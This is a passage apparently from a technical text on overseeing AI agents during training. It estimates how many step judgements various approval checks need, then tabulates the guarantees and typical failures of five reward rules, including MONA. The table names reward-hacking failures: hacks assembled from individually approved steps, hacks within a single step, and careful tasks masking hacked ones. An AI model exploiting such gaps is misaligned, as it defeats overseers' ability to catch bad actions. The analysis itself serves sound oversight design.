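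A developer who only wants to update the multiplier for a limit on average approval can avoid most of this work by scoring one random step per attempt. That gives 8,000 judgements, enough to estimate average approval to within about 0.002 if scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across steps. Random checks are much less useful for a limit on every step. If one of an attempt's 40 steps is unacceptable, judging four at random gives a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires judging 38.

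False alarms also accumulate over a long task. An overseer who wrongly rejects 1% of good steps will reject at least one step in 33% of honest 40-step attempts. Taking the majority of three independent judgements would lower that 33% to about 1%, but raise the total to 960,000 judgements per round.

Judgements also take longer as the transcript grows. If an attempt has 40 steps of 500 tokens each and the overseer rereads the whole transcript before each judgement, it processes 410,000 tokens, about 20 times the length of the finished transcript. Storing the overseer's earlier calculations can avoid much of this repeated work.

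Checking the finished agent takes further work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 1,000 contains an unacceptable step, a developer needs to check about 3,000 tasks and find no such step in any of them. At 40 judgements per task, that is 120,000 judgements, which would take a person 1,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

These costs fall differently on each rule:

| Rule | What the developer sets | Guarantee | Typical failure | Main cost |
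|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weight on approval | The best total at that weight, but no minimum approval | A small change in the weight switches the agent to a hack | Repeated training runs to find a weight |
| Limit on average approval | Limit and multiplier step size | Average approval meets the limit, if some policy can meet it and training converges | Careful tasks make up for hacked ones | Violations during training, and much more data if the final policy may not break the limit at all |
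| Limit on every step | Step limit and a way to enforce it | No step scores below the limit, if enforcement works | A hack made of approved steps, or a state with no acceptable next step | A judgement for every step |
| Strict priority | Slack | Approval within the slack of the best attainable, if training finds the best | A timid agent that ignores outcome reward | Lost outcome reward, and often a separate search for the highest approval |
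| MONA | Size of a step | No training incentive to control later states, if approval doesn't depend on later results | A hack within a single step | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee |
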